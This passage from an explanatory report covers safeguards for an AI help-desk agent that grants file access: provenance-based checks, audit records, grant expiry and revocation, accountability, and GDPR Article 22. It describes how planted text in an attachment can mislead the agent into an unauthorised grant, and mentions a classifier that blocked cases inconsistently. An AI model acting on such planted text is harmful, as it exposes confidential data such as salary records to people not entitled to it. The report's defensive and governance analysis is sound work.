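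Using a different company's model might remove some shared habits, but it wouldn't reveal whether Helen approved. The second check needs different evidence to establish that. Hossain and colleagues built such a check from ordinary software that traces where each file came from and compares each action with the user's restrictions. For one agent, the check reduced runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. But the check depends on complete records. When some were missing and the software blocked whatever it couldn't assess, the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks.

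### Records that can explain a grant

If every check fails, an investigator needs to reconstruct what happened. For a grant to Paul, the company should keep at least seven things.

| Record | In Paul's case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Request | His email and the account that sent it | Who asked, and for what |
| Sources read | The attachment, policy page and directory entry, with their authors and versions | Whose text could have influenced the decision |
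| Policy version | The rule for the finance folder that day | Whether the rule was wrong or the agent misapplied it |
| Model version | The model, its instructions and any backup model that took over | Which other decisions may contain the same mistake |
| Decision | The recommendation and the exact tool call | What the model concluded, and what changed |
| Approver | The approver's account, the time and the screen she saw | Whether someone with authority approved this particular grant |
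| Executing identity | The account and token that edited the group | Whose rights the system used |

Many ordinary logs would omit the second row. NIST's catalogue of security controls (SP 800-53) calls for audit records that establish what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who was involved. A log could meet that standard without mentioning the attachment that led the model to its decision.

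The company has to save the model's output, because running the model again may not reproduce it. Gomes and McPeak looked for cases that Cursor's classifier allowed on some runs and blocked on others. The company also has to save each document as the model read it, since Paul could edit a wiki page afterwards. The host should write these records to a place where the agent can't alter them. The records will contain confidential text, so few people should be able to read them.

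Incomplete records limit what a company can say later. In its breach notice, for instance, Meta gave only an upper bound on the number of compromised accounts.

Logs can also help catch a wrong grant if something checks them. Every night, a simple program could compare new members of "finance-read" with the records in the approval system and report anyone who has no matching approval. It would find Paul without judging his attachment. But the report, like Manus's warning, would come after the event.

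### Expiry and reversal

An end date limits the damage from a wrong grant that nobody notices. If the help desk's ten wrong grants a year never expire and access reviews miss them, after three years 30 people will have access they shouldn't have. If each grant expires after 30 days, an average of about 0.8 (10 × 30/365) will be active at any time.

Short grants work only if each renewal requires new evidence. An agent that treats Paul's earlier access as a reason to extend it would make a mistaken 30-day grant permanent. Short grants also create more requests, which could worsen approval fatigue. A company can reduce the extra requests by matching the end date to something it already records, such as the end of a project.

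Someone also needs to be able to end a grant early. In September 2025, Manmeet Bawa announced a preview feature in Microsoft Entra that lets approvers revoke access they have approved. Removing Paul from the group may not be enough, because a token issued that morning may keep working until it expires. The company should cancel his tokens and sessions, then check whether he shared files with another account or gave anyone else access. It should also look for other grants that relied on the same attachment, policy page or saved note.

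### Who is accountable?

If Ruth approves a bad recommendation, the log will show her as the approver. Baumer and colleagues doubt that this always assigns responsibility correctly. A reviewer with thousands of permissions to check is held responsible for decisions she can't fully understand. If the software preselects her answers and she stops thinking about them, whoever designed the defaults shares the responsibility.

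Under NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), an organisation's executives are responsible for decisions about the risks of its AI systems. Under SP 800-53, which applies to US federal agencies, organisations must appoint account managers and specify who must approve account requests. NIST's concept paper on agents doesn't yet set rules.

In *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency say that providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, and should tell customers about risks they can't remove. Under this approach, the vendor of the help desk's agent would be responsible for disclosing that planted text can mislead it, and the company's executives would be responsible for letting it edit groups anyway.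 Ruth would be responsible for decisions she had the time and information to make. This is guidance, so a court might divide liability differently.

### Does GDPR Article 22 apply to workplace access?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

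Most workplace access decisions probably don't affect people enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. If the agent refuses Paul the finance folder and he has to wait a day for Ruth, he is inconvenienced. But locking someone out of the system she needs to earn a living can have a large enough effect. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and found that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic.

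Adding an approver therefore takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the approver has the authority and information to change the result. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a model's recommendation to cut off a worker's access might count as the decision if managers almost always follow it.

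Article 22 protects the person a decision is about, so it could help a contractor whom the agent wrongly shuts out of his work, but it offers little protection against a wrong grant. If Paul gets into the folder and reads employees' salary records, those employees would have to rely on other parts of the GDPR, which require the company to keep personal data appropriately secure. The company must also report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.
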